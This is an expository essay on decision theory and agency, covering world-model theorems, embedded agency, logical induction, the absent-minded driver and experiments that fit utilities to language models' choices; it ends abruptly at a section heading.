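Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do affect the environment. They vary the agent's instructions but not the environment. An instruction can chain up to *n* sub-goals and can offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault".

The result assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the effects of its actions don't change over time. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, and never chooses at random. For every instruction with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. So δ is now a relative failure rate. If it is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best policy would.

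Suppose an observer wants to use the robot's policy to work out the chance that the bridge is open. The observer tells the robot to try the bridge 10 times and lets it choose between two goals: getting across at most *r* times, or getting across more than *r* times. The robot has to turn left at the start for the first goal and right for the second, so its first move shows which goal it has chosen.

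If the bridge is open with probability 0.7 on each attempt, the chance of crossing more than 6 times is 0.65, so an optimal robot chooses the second goal when *r* is 6. When *r* is 7, it chooses the first, because the chance of crossing at most 7 times is 0.62. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the range would narrow to about 0.694 to 0.704.

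A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point, which makes the estimate less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that for an event with probability *P*, the error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the bridge, this gives:

| Number of sub-goals | Maximum error if δ = 0.1 | Maximum error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

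The maximum error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of *n*, so a chain 100 times as long makes it about 10 times smaller. A robot must have an accurate model if it succeeds even a tenth as often as the best policy on chains of 1,000 sub-goals.

But the robot can be ignorant of rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the maximum error with 100 sub-goals and a δ of 0.1 is about 0.0047, more than four times the probability. The robot could therefore meet the standard even if its policy didn't reflect that the event is possible.

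The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about what happens next. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

*General agents contain world models* also tests a version of its method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as one over the square root of *n*. The paper leaves open what happens when an agent sees only part of the state. Two later works address such cases. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partially observed and stochastic settings, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026)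 presents theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

Combining the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to know more to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals. In the depot, a robot that only receives new goals can rely on the lamp usually being green when the bridge is open. If someone might jam the lamp on green, the robot also has to know that the bridge affects the lamp, not the other way around.

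### Why the agent need not store the model

In both methods, the observer gives the agent problems, watches what it does, and calculates a model from the answers, without looking inside the agent. The methods would work just as well on a lookup table with a row for every instruction and history. The observer could extract the 0.7 from this table even though the number doesn't appear in any row. Similarly, we could calculate the moon's orbital period from a year's tide table that doesn't list it.

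Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, but they don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what it knows. Since the policy depends on the agent's inner workings, the information must be somewhere inside the agent. But no single part need be something an engineer could read as a map, and the only way to recover the information may be to query the agent many times.

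They nevertheless conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior can arise without explicit representations. The theorem is a good argument against trying to build a general agent that doesn't learn how the world works. It is a weaker argument against Brooks, because a policy can encode information without representing it explicitly. Part of the disagreement is over the term "world model", whose meaning *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls surprisingly ambiguous. The paper notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

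The extracted model may also differ from what the agent believes. The method recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world, so it wouldn't work on the robot with the out-of-date map. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own model if we assume the agent does well by that model's standards, but this assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

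### Reading internal states as beliefs

To apply Biehl and Virgo's test, we need to know all of a machine's internal states and how each input changes them. The test checks whether those states can be read as credences that follow Bayes' rule and lead to the best actions for some goal.

Their worked example is a machine that stores a number *m* between 0 and 1, receives input 1 or 2 at each step, and produces output 1 or 2. If *m* is at least 0.1188, the machine produces output 2. If input 2 then arrives, it replaces *m* with

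12 ÷ (40 − 5*m*) − 0.2.

Nothing about this formula suggests a belief. But suppose we interpret *m* as the machine's credence that some hidden condition holds. In the decision problem that Biehl and Virgo attribute to the machine, the condition can change between steps, so a credence of 0.5 becomes 0.45 before the next input arrives. Input 2 has a probability of 0.1 if the condition holds and 0.6 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the new credence is

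(0.45 × 0.1) ÷ (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.12,

and the machine's formula also gives 0.12. If input 2 arrives again, both methods give about 0.105. This is below 0.1188, so the machine switches to output 1. In this decision problem, the best action changes at exactly the same credence.

The test depends only on the machine, so the hidden condition doesn't have to exist. Biehl and Virgo even allow an interpretation in which a machine with no outputs influences the world.

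Their test also has a version of the trivial utility function. We can interpret any machine that contains no randomness as believing in a hidden world whose state always matches the machine's own, with a reward for whatever output the machine produces in that state. Its beliefs then follow Bayes' rule and its outputs are optimal, so it passes the test.

The test becomes informative once we limit what the beliefs and goals can be about. Suppose we say that the robot's stored number is its credence that the bridge is open, and that the robot doesn't expect the bridge to change before it gets there. If a green lamp raises the number from 0.7 to 0.8 and a red lamp raises it to 0.9, the interpretation fails whatever the robot believes about the lamp, because under Bayes' rule the possible outcomes of an observation can't all raise a credence.

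A lookup table can still pass the test. Its internal state is the history of inputs so far, and an interpreter can assign each history the credence that Bayes' rule would give. If the table lists the best action for each credence, it meets every condition. The test therefore shows that a machine's states can carry beliefs, but not that the machine calculates them or searches for a good action. To exclude the table, we need something like Altair's limit on length, or new situations that the table doesn't cover.

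### Requiring more than good choices

Some researchers think that agency requires more than consistent beliefs and good choices. The four conditions that Abel and colleagues discuss come from the work of Barandiaran and colleagues, who link agency to self-maintenance. On their account, an agent's actions help to keep it in existence, and this is why some outcomes are good or bad for it. A bacterium that swims toward sugar qualifies. The courier robot doesn't, because it would last just as long if it delivered no parcels. It would come closer to qualifying if its electricity supply depended on making deliveries.

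If an object maintains itself, that is a reason to say that its goal belongs to it and not to its designer. But self-maintenance is a poor guide to what an object can do, since a bacterium maintains itself and a chess program that plans many moves ahead does not.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, focus on what a system can do. They list seven capacities:

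- representing the environment, its own state and its options
- having goals and directing resources toward them
- assigning expected values to its options
- selecting and starting actions
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring its own progress
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this without outside control

Chai and Railton treat these capacities as matters of degree, so each system has a profile instead of a single score. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of them. A sponge larva can't plan, but it can swim toward light, avoid immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room. They count both the larva and the vacuum cleaner as limited agents, unlike a grain of sand that happens to drift along the same path as the larva. They also accept that an agent's goals can come from someone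 else, so the courier robot could be an agent on their account, though not on Barandiaran and colleagues'.

On this approach, the lookup table matches the original robot's behavior but has a much lower profile, because it doesn't calculate expected values, plan or learn. Chai and Railton's list separates the capacities a robot would need in a new town, so it is more useful than a yes-or-no definition for deciding how far to trust the robot there.

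### Is agency a natural kind?

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided, rather than just what people find useful. One critic argues that agency isn't a natural kind. He compares it to personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that once we know all the physical and psychological facts about a person over time, there is no further fact about whether it is the same person. Similarly, the critic regards "agent" as a convenient summary of facts about how a system makes decisions. The summary works well when applied to people but may mislead us about machines. He mainly worries that people who treat agency as a natural kind also tend to treat utility maximization as its ideal form, and then expect every agent to develop toward it.

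Another researcher commented that the critic hadn't explained what he meant by a natural kind. The commenter argued that if a natural kind is a concept that is useful in science, as the philosopher W. V. Quine held, then agency is as much a natural kind as many concepts in biology. The commenter also thought that utility maximization belongs to the theory of rationality and isn't central to agency. The critic conceded that "natural kind" may not have been the most helpful term. He agreed about rationality, but said that people often assume without argument that agents will try to become rational.

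After these concessions, the two mostly agree. The critic's worry is justified, since the theorems about world-models don't imply that an agent has a utility function. But the worry doesn't count against less demanding ideas of agency. Chai and Railton call their seven capacities a "functional kind" because together the capacities allow a system to pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. This claim doesn't require a sharp line between agents and everything else.

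How much we can infer from calling an object an agent depends on whether the capacities usually occur together. In animals they evolved together, so an animal that plans can probably also learn. Engineers can install one without the others, so someone who finds a route planner inside the courier robot still has to check whether the robot updates its map when a bridge closes.

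## Allowing for limited computation and for agents inside the world they model

The standard theory describes an agent that is outside its world, knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and gives some credence to the true description of the world from the start. A courier robot isn't such an agent, even with a route planner and an up-to-date map, because it is part of the town, runs on a small processor, and can't store a model of everything that affects the bridge.

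*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, can hold every possible version of it in his head, and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kinds of parts, and her choice is a fact about it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, resembles Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

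### Credences about one's own choice

In Jeffrey's theory, the robot can have a credence of 0.5 that it will take the bridge. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that anyone can have such a credence while deciding what to do. Rabinowicz examines two of their arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*

An agent's bets on its own actions may not reveal how likely it thinks those actions are, which is a problem for the argument that ties credences to betting odds. Suppose the bridge has an expected utility of 0.7 and the detour 0.6, and a dispatcher offers the robot an even bet that it will take the detour. If the stake is worth 0.15, the robot should accept and take the detour, for a total of 0.75. If the stake is worth 0.08, accepting and taking the detour would bring it only 0.68, so it should refuse and take the bridge. The odds are the same in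 both cases, but the robot's answer changes with the amount it can gain.

The other argument is that an agent's credences about its options don't help it choose between them. Jeffrey's own formula supports this, because the credence in an act is a factor of both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. When the robot's credence in taking the bridge was 0.5, "I take the bridge" had a desirability of 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. If that credence falls to 0.1, the desirability is 0.07 ÷ 0.1, which is still 0.7.

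A defender of Jeffrey can accept this calculation and reply that such credences are still possible and do no harm. They can also be useful. A robot that has to tell a customer when to be at home needs a forecast of its route, even if it hasn't finished choosing one. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, suggests many theoretical roles for these credences and rejects the main arguments against them. In one of his examples, you will choose between red and white wine tonight. You may already have a credence about which you will pick, and he sees no reason why you must lose it when you start to deliberate. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, was not persuaded by earlier criticism from Rabinowicz, who thought that even if the thesis in Levi's title were true, it would matter less for theories of rational choice than its supporters claim.

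The betting argument seems weak, because a bet can fail to reveal a credence that exists. The doubtful robot had a credence of 0.5 that the bridge was open, although it bet as if it were 0.7. Levi and Spohn have a good case if a credence is only a betting rate. But if a credence is whatever state an agent uses to make forecasts, the robot can form one about its own route by reading its own code.

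*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more modest thesis that some free choices are unpredictable even to someone who knows everything about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that does the opposite of whatever a forecaster tells it that it will do. The forecaster may still know what the agent will do, but telling the agent would make the prediction false.

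### When self-knowledge leads to a bad choice

If the robot is certain that it will take the bridge, its credence in taking the detour is zero, and Jeffrey's formula for the detour becomes 0 ÷ 0. Agents that reason by logical proof instead of probability have a worse problem, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its world. The world pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the $10. We would expect it to take the $10, but consider the statement *P*: "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing."

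1. Suppose there is a proof of *P*. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of *P* is then true. So is the second half, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true, and the agent's logic is strong enough to prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*.

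The proof of *P* therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5. The agent makes no logical mistake. Its belief that taking the $10 would get it nothing is true, but only because it doesn't take the $10.

The program is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because finding a proof can only make it take the $5. A fairer program could act on the first proof it finds about the two bills. In this simple world it would take the $10, because the sensible proof is short. But in a world that pays the same amounts by a more complicated process, the misleading proof can be shorter.

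Adding some uncertainty doesn't reliably help. Suppose the chance that the bridge is open falls to 0.5, which makes the detour the better route. The robot is still almost sure it will take the bridge. It thinks it would take the detour only if a fault damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably lose the parcel too. "I take the detour" might then have a desirability of only 0.1, so the robot takes the bridge, as it expected to. All its credences may be accurate, including the one about the damaged circuits.

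Designers can make the robot try each route occasionally, at times it can't predict, so that it learns what happens on the detour when its circuits are fine. This works at the river but fails in some other cases. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a would-be security guard whose interviewer can tell what kind of person he is. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but a policy of stealing would cost him the job, so the results of random thefts would mislead him about the results of that policy.

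A decision table avoids these problems because whoever draws it up has already separated the agent from the world and filled in what each act would lead to. An agent inside the world has to work this out for itself. It could avoid the division by zero by having no credences about its own acts, but an ideal Bayesian that knows its own code must have them, because it knows everything that follows from the code, including what it will do.

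### Credences about unproved statements

Suppose a computer program sets the timetable for the swing bridge, and the robot has a copy that takes an hour to run. Whether the bridge will be open follows from the code, so an ideal Bayesian who knew the code would have a credence of 0 or 1. The robot has to leave in five minutes, so it needs a credence between 0 and 1, although the only thing it lacks is the result of a calculation.

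Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for limited computation, because it assigns a probability of 1 to every logical truth. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can assign probabilities that fit all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. If an agent starts with inconsistent probabilities and updates them on each new theorem, they may swing wildly instead of settling down. Someone who has calculated further than the agent can also offer it bets on which it is sure to lose.

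In 2016 Garrabrant and several co-authors proposed a weaker standard called logical induction. As Levine describes it, the agent sets a price each day for every arithmetical statement, as if the statements were stocks, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. If a share pays 1 when the statement is true and nothing when it is false, we can treat its price as a credence. The prices meet the standard if no trader who works in polynomial time (roughly, who calculates each day's trades fairly quickly) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The original algorithm finds such prices by simulating a growing list of traders, limiting their losses, pooling their orders, and looking for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing.

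This standard rules out prices that swing forever. If the price of a statement kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one. She would gain at least 0.2 each time and never risk more than 0.4.

It also makes the agent learn frequencies. Suppose the timetable program opens the bridge on 70% of mornings, no quick method predicts which ones, and the program finishes running each evening. If the morning price of "the bridge opens today" stayed at 0.6, a trader who bought one share every morning would gain 0.1 per share on average, and the total profit would grow without limit. So the price can't stay at 0.6 forever.

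But it could stay there for a million mornings, and the trader would gain about 100,000, a large but finite profit. The guarantee is about the long run, so it doesn't limit how wrong the robot can be this morning. It also doesn't cover patterns that take too long to compute. The original algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The guarantee also covers only prices, not choices, and Demski and Garrabrant note that agents without logical omniscience can still have the trouble with the $5 bill.

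Logical uncertainty also affects how we test for beliefs. If the robot runs part of the timetable program while it waits at the depot, its credence that the bridge will be open might rise from 0.7 to 0.9 without any new input. The robot is using its time sensibly, so an interpreter would be wrong to deny that the stored number is a credence just because it changed when there was no input to update on by Bayes' rule.

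### A world missing from the prior

A Bayesian learner does well if its prior gives some probability to the true world. Even if the prior excludes the true world, the learner's predictions can't be much worse than those of any hypothesis the prior includes. For example, if a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/8, the learner's total log loss will exceed that of the hypothesis by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however many predictions the learner makes.

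However, its beliefs about how the world works may never settle. Suppose the bridge has a 0.5 chance of being open each morning, but the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the chance is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. Each open morning multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each closed morning divides them by 1.5. After 10 more open mornings than closed ones, the robot is 98% sure that the chance is 0.6. Over an endless series of mornings, open and closed mornings will each lead by 10 again and again, so the robot will keep becoming almost certain of one false hypothesis and then of the other. Demski and Garrabrant report that the known proofs that AIXI's *actions* are good assume that its prior includes the true world.

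A bigger prior doesn't always solve the problem, because the world may respond to the agent's beliefs. Suppose the warden reads the robot's credence that the bridge will be open, then closes the bridge if that number is above 0.5 and opens it otherwise, so that any credence turns out wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false. If the warden had to ask the oracle whether the chance of an open bridge exceeded one half, he could get a random answer, and a credence of 0.5 would be correct. But agents based on these oracles need unlimited computing power.

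Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed another approach, infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions and so can leave some matters open. For each act, the agent finds the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then picks the act for which this is highest.

Suppose the robot's hypothesis is only that the chance of an open bridge lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The worst-case value of the bridge is 0.5 and that of the detour is 0.6, so the robot takes the detour. A robot with a single credence of 0.5 would also take the detour, but the two robots would choose differently between some bets. The infra-Bayesian robot prefers a 0.55 chance of a battery to a bet that wins a battery if the bridge is open, because the worst-case chance of winning that bet is 0.5. It also prefers a 0.4 chance of a battery to a bet that wins one if the bridge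 is closed, where the worst-case chance is 0.2. No single credence could produce both preferences, because it would have to be below 0.55 for "open" and below 0.4 for "closed", and the two must add up to 1.

The robot's preferences also violate independence. It prefers the 0.4 chance to the bet on "closed", but it would reverse that ranking if a fair coin flip could replace either one with the bet on "open". A coin flip between the two bets gives it a 0.5 chance of a battery however likely the bridge is to be open, while a coin flip between the 0.4 chance and the bet on "open" gives it only a 0.45 chance in the worst case. So the robot has a utility function over outcomes, but it doesn't maximize expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

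This caution makes it possible to use an incomplete theory. Suppose half of all nights are dry, and the robot's hypothesis is that the bridge is open at least 80% of the time after a dry night. The hypothesis leaves wet nights open. If the robot takes the bridge after dry nights and the detour after wet ones, its average utility is at least

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

This holds no matter how complicated the process that closes the bridge after wet nights is. The prior doesn't need to include a complete description of the true world, as long as the true world fits one of these partial descriptions. The drawback is that if the bridge is actually open after 90% of wet nights, the robot gives up an average of 0.3 each morning after a wet night.

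Learning is also more complicated, because an agent that updates each distribution separately and then takes the worst case again may abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by tracking the utility the plan would have produced in the cases the observation has ruled out. The updated state therefore depends partly on what the agent wants, as in value-laden filtering.

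### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an agent who, unlike those discussed so far, forgets what he did. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

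If he plans to turn at every exit, he ends up in the disastrous area. If he plans never to turn, he ends up at the motel. But suppose he continues at each exit with probability *q*, using a fresh random choice each time. He gets home with probability *q*(1 − *q*) and reaches the motel with probability *q*², so his expected payoff is

4*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*² = 4*q* − 3*q*².

This is highest when 4 − 6*q* = 0, or *q* = 2/3.

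| Chance of continuing | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best plan is therefore random. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a random plan can do better than every non-random plan only when the agent cannot tell an earlier decision from a later one on the same trip.

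They also find that the plan conflicts with the driver's reasoning when he reaches an exit. Under the best plan, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two-thirds of trips, so at any exit he should have a credence of 0.6 that it is the first. If he now recalculates the best probability of continuing, assuming he will use the same probability at any later exit, he gets 1/3 instead of the plan's 2/3. He wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences are the same.

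Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. The conflict disappears if the driver chooses only for the exit he is at and assumes that he follows the plan at the other. If he continues, his expected payoff is 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. If he turns, it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that the best plan is stable when we treat the driver at each exit as a separate decision-maker. This seems the better way to reason, because turning now doesn't change what he did or will do at another exit.

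The driver's beliefs are still unusual. In the version from McGregor and colleagues, only the second exit counts as success, and the best memoryless policy is a fair coin toss. We can initially describe the driver as believing that he is at the start of the road and wanting to take the second exit. Once he has passed the first exit, the updated description is that he believes the next exit is the right one. The best policy would then be to turn for certain, but he still tosses his coin. So the description no longer fits him after the update, even with value-laden filtering.

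McGregor and colleagues prove that the update does work if the agent can combine any two policies open to it by following one and switching to the other after a particular history. An agent without memory can't do this, because it would have to know when to switch.

### Optimal within limits

The driver does as well as a driver with no memory can. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a general standard of this kind, called bounded optimality. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would have a higher expected utility in the environments the machine faces.

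For example, the robot could spend an hour running the timetable program and then take the bridge if it is open and the detour if it isn't. Without the delay, this would have an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. If the delay lowers this by 0.25, to 0.63, the program "always take the bridge" is better, because it scores 0.7. With a faster processor, the delay might lower it by only 0.05, and running the timetable program would be better. The best program therefore depends on the processor, even though the robot's goal and information are the same in both cases. The program "always take the bridge" also contains no credences or utilities, although whoever compared the programs used a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is open and a utility of 0.6 for the detour.

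Such a standard can be empty if we can choose the limits freely. McGregor and colleagues define optimality relative to any set of policies, and if the set contains only the policy the object follows, that policy is optimal for every goal. An observer could explain the robot's Monday bug by inventing a limit that prevents it from taking the detour that day. We therefore need independent evidence for the limits, such as the size of the robot's memory or the speed of its processor. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an account of how an agent processes information would have to explain its pattern of delays and errors. For example, a robot that takes longer to choose when the map is more complicated is probably calculating something.

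With the limits fixed, we can test the description by changing what the agent stands to gain. If the motel is worth *m*, with *m* between 0 and 2, the driver does best by continuing with probability 2 ÷ (4 − *m*). This probability is 1/2 if the motel is worth nothing, 2/3 if it is worth 1, and 1 if it is worth 2. A driver whose plans followed this formula would show that he wants to get home and knows that he is forgetful. We couldn't predict how his plans change with *m* if we described him only as turning a third of the time.

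So "optimal within limits" can still be a claim about beliefs and goals, but these may not belong to the object that acts. The man in the bar knows the road, wants to get home and chooses a plan that allows for his poor memory. At the exits he only has to carry out the plan, and a machine that took each exit with probability 1/3 would do that just as well.

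## Applying the tests to language models

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It generates text by picking one token at a time and adding it to the text so far. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times without including the earlier answers in its input, which makes models much easier to test for consistency than people. But as with the forgetful driver, we first have to ask which object would have the beliefs and goals.

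### Which part of a language model is the agent?

Suppose a company lets a language model choose the courier robot's route each morning. The agent could be any of four things:

- the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that every copy of the model shares
- the character that developers train the model to play, usually a helpful assistant
- a single conversation, in which the model sees only the text so far
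- the model together with its tools and a memory that lasts from one day to the next

This choice can determine whether there is any inconsistency to find. Suppose the company's staff sometimes tell the model to play one of three couriers, who rank the routes differently:

| Courier | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | bridge | detour | ferry |
| Careful | detour | ferry | bridge |
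| Thrifty | ferry | bridge | detour |

If the staff pick a courier at random each time, the model chooses the bridge over the detour, the detour over the ferry, and the ferry over the bridge, each two-thirds of the time. The weights therefore have circular preferences, although each character's ranking is consistent.

If each conversation is a separate agent, no agent's choices form a circle, because none makes all three comparisons. A model that remembers earlier conversations can refuse any slot that is worse than one it gave up yesterday, and so avoid a loss that a trader could inflict on the same weights across separate conversations without memory.

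*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends giving a model one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that choices made in different roles should agree. This is sensible but doesn't guarantee consistency. Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that giving models roles such as "biotechnology expert" made their choices much less consistent.

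Tools can also change what the same weights do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models free time. When the models could only write, they behaved alike, and a labeling model classified 336 of the 400 essays as "contemplative". When they could also search the web and run programs, they did different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The essays would have been a poor guide to what each model would do with tools.

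Most of the experiments below pool a model's answers to many separate prompts, so they treat the weights, used with one style of prompt, as the agent.

### Fitting utilities to stated choices

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted utilities to the answers. According to Wang and colleagues, the outcomes included a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak, and the more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Andrews adds that the larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. The experiment tests whether preferences are consistent, but it relies on the assumption that a model's stated choices are a guide to what it would do.

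Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the same fitting method on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes came from four domains: saving the lives of people of a given religion, saving the lives of people of a given nationality, saving the lives of animals of a given species, and government policies. Utilities fitted to some of each model's choices predicted the rest with 94.4% accuracy on average, and with at least 88.9% accuracy for every combination of model and domain.

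So a single ranking describes each model's choices within a domain well. But the fitted numbers are utilities in a weaker sense than the courier robot's 0.6, because they needn't predict how the model would choose between lotteries. The method assumes that the more one outcome's utility exceeds another's, the more often the model will choose it. If a model picks early over on-time delivery 90% of the time, and on-time over no delivery 90% of the time, the method puts the utility of on-time delivery halfway between the other two.

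### Offering a model what it says it wants

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They asked each model to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They told the model that the work was for a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which didn't see the promised outcomes, judged which piece was better.

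The high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties and weighting each combination of model, task and domain equally. The researchers ran three other comparisons to check that the prompts and judges could detect a difference if there was one.

| What differed between the prompts | Side whose wins are counted | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | high-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
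| With or without an appeal to try hard | with the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" or "a skilled essayist" | world-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The appeal to try hard had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the high-ranked outcomes had no clear effect in any. The appeal also changed the work in ways the judges tended to favor. It made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two words. The appeal also deepened the arguments in essays and made translations more fluent, and a high-ranked outcome had no clear effect on either.

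Zhou and Ackerman also rule out several other explanations. The appeal showed that the models could have done better. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before they wrote essays produced larger effects. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

The remaining difficulty is that effort depends on belief as well as desire. The benefit of trying harder is roughly

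credence that the offer is real × increase in the chance of winning × utility of the prize.

If a model gives almost no credence to the sponsor's existence, the product of its credence and its desire for the prize is close to zero, however much it wants the prize. The experiment assumes that the models believe the offer. The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which is some evidence that they take the offer seriously. But developers train models to react badly to harmful requests, and a model could react this way without believing in a sponsor.

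Zhou and Ackerman conclude that worrying preferences of this kind are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable if the concern is how hard a model will work for a goal, but less reassuring if the model's job is to choose, because a model that advises a charity on whom to help can act on its ranking directly. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. They also left out the most advanced models because of cost.

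### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues required 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to carry out the tasks they chose. Each prompt offered two tasks, and the model named one on the first line of its answer and then began it.

In one experiment, the tasks were 200 questions, most of them from Quora. Twenty were artificial, designed to elicit the kind of writing that models produce when they can write anything. Nearly every model preferred these to the other kinds, and all of them tended to avoid questions that called for product recommendations or ethical judgments. Most models would choose their favorite kind of question over their least favorite 97% of the time.

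The researchers measured consistency by how often a model's choices among three questions ran in a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A). Circles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. This agrees with what Mazeika and colleagues found for stated preferences. But some models strongly favor whichever option comes first, or second. If a model always took the first option and the order was random, a quarter of its triples would be circles, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

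When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened only to −0.60. In another experiment, which used professional tasks such as those of engineers and estate agents, leaving out the biased models weakened it to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues argue that circular preferences count as incoherent whether or not position causes them. Whether they do depends on how we describe the options, because a model that always takes the first task is choosing consistently by position even though it has no consistent preference between tasks.

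The experiments also assume that we know what a model expects from each task. Wang and colleagues offered models a choice between a task and a version with twice as many items. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. They call this "tedium aversion", but a model whose only goal was to avoid mistakes might choose the same way. If it had a 1% chance of misplacing each word, it would sort 80 words perfectly 45% of the time and 160 words only 20% of the time. Metaphors have no single right answer, so it would have less reason to choose the shorter version.

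### Choosing between investments

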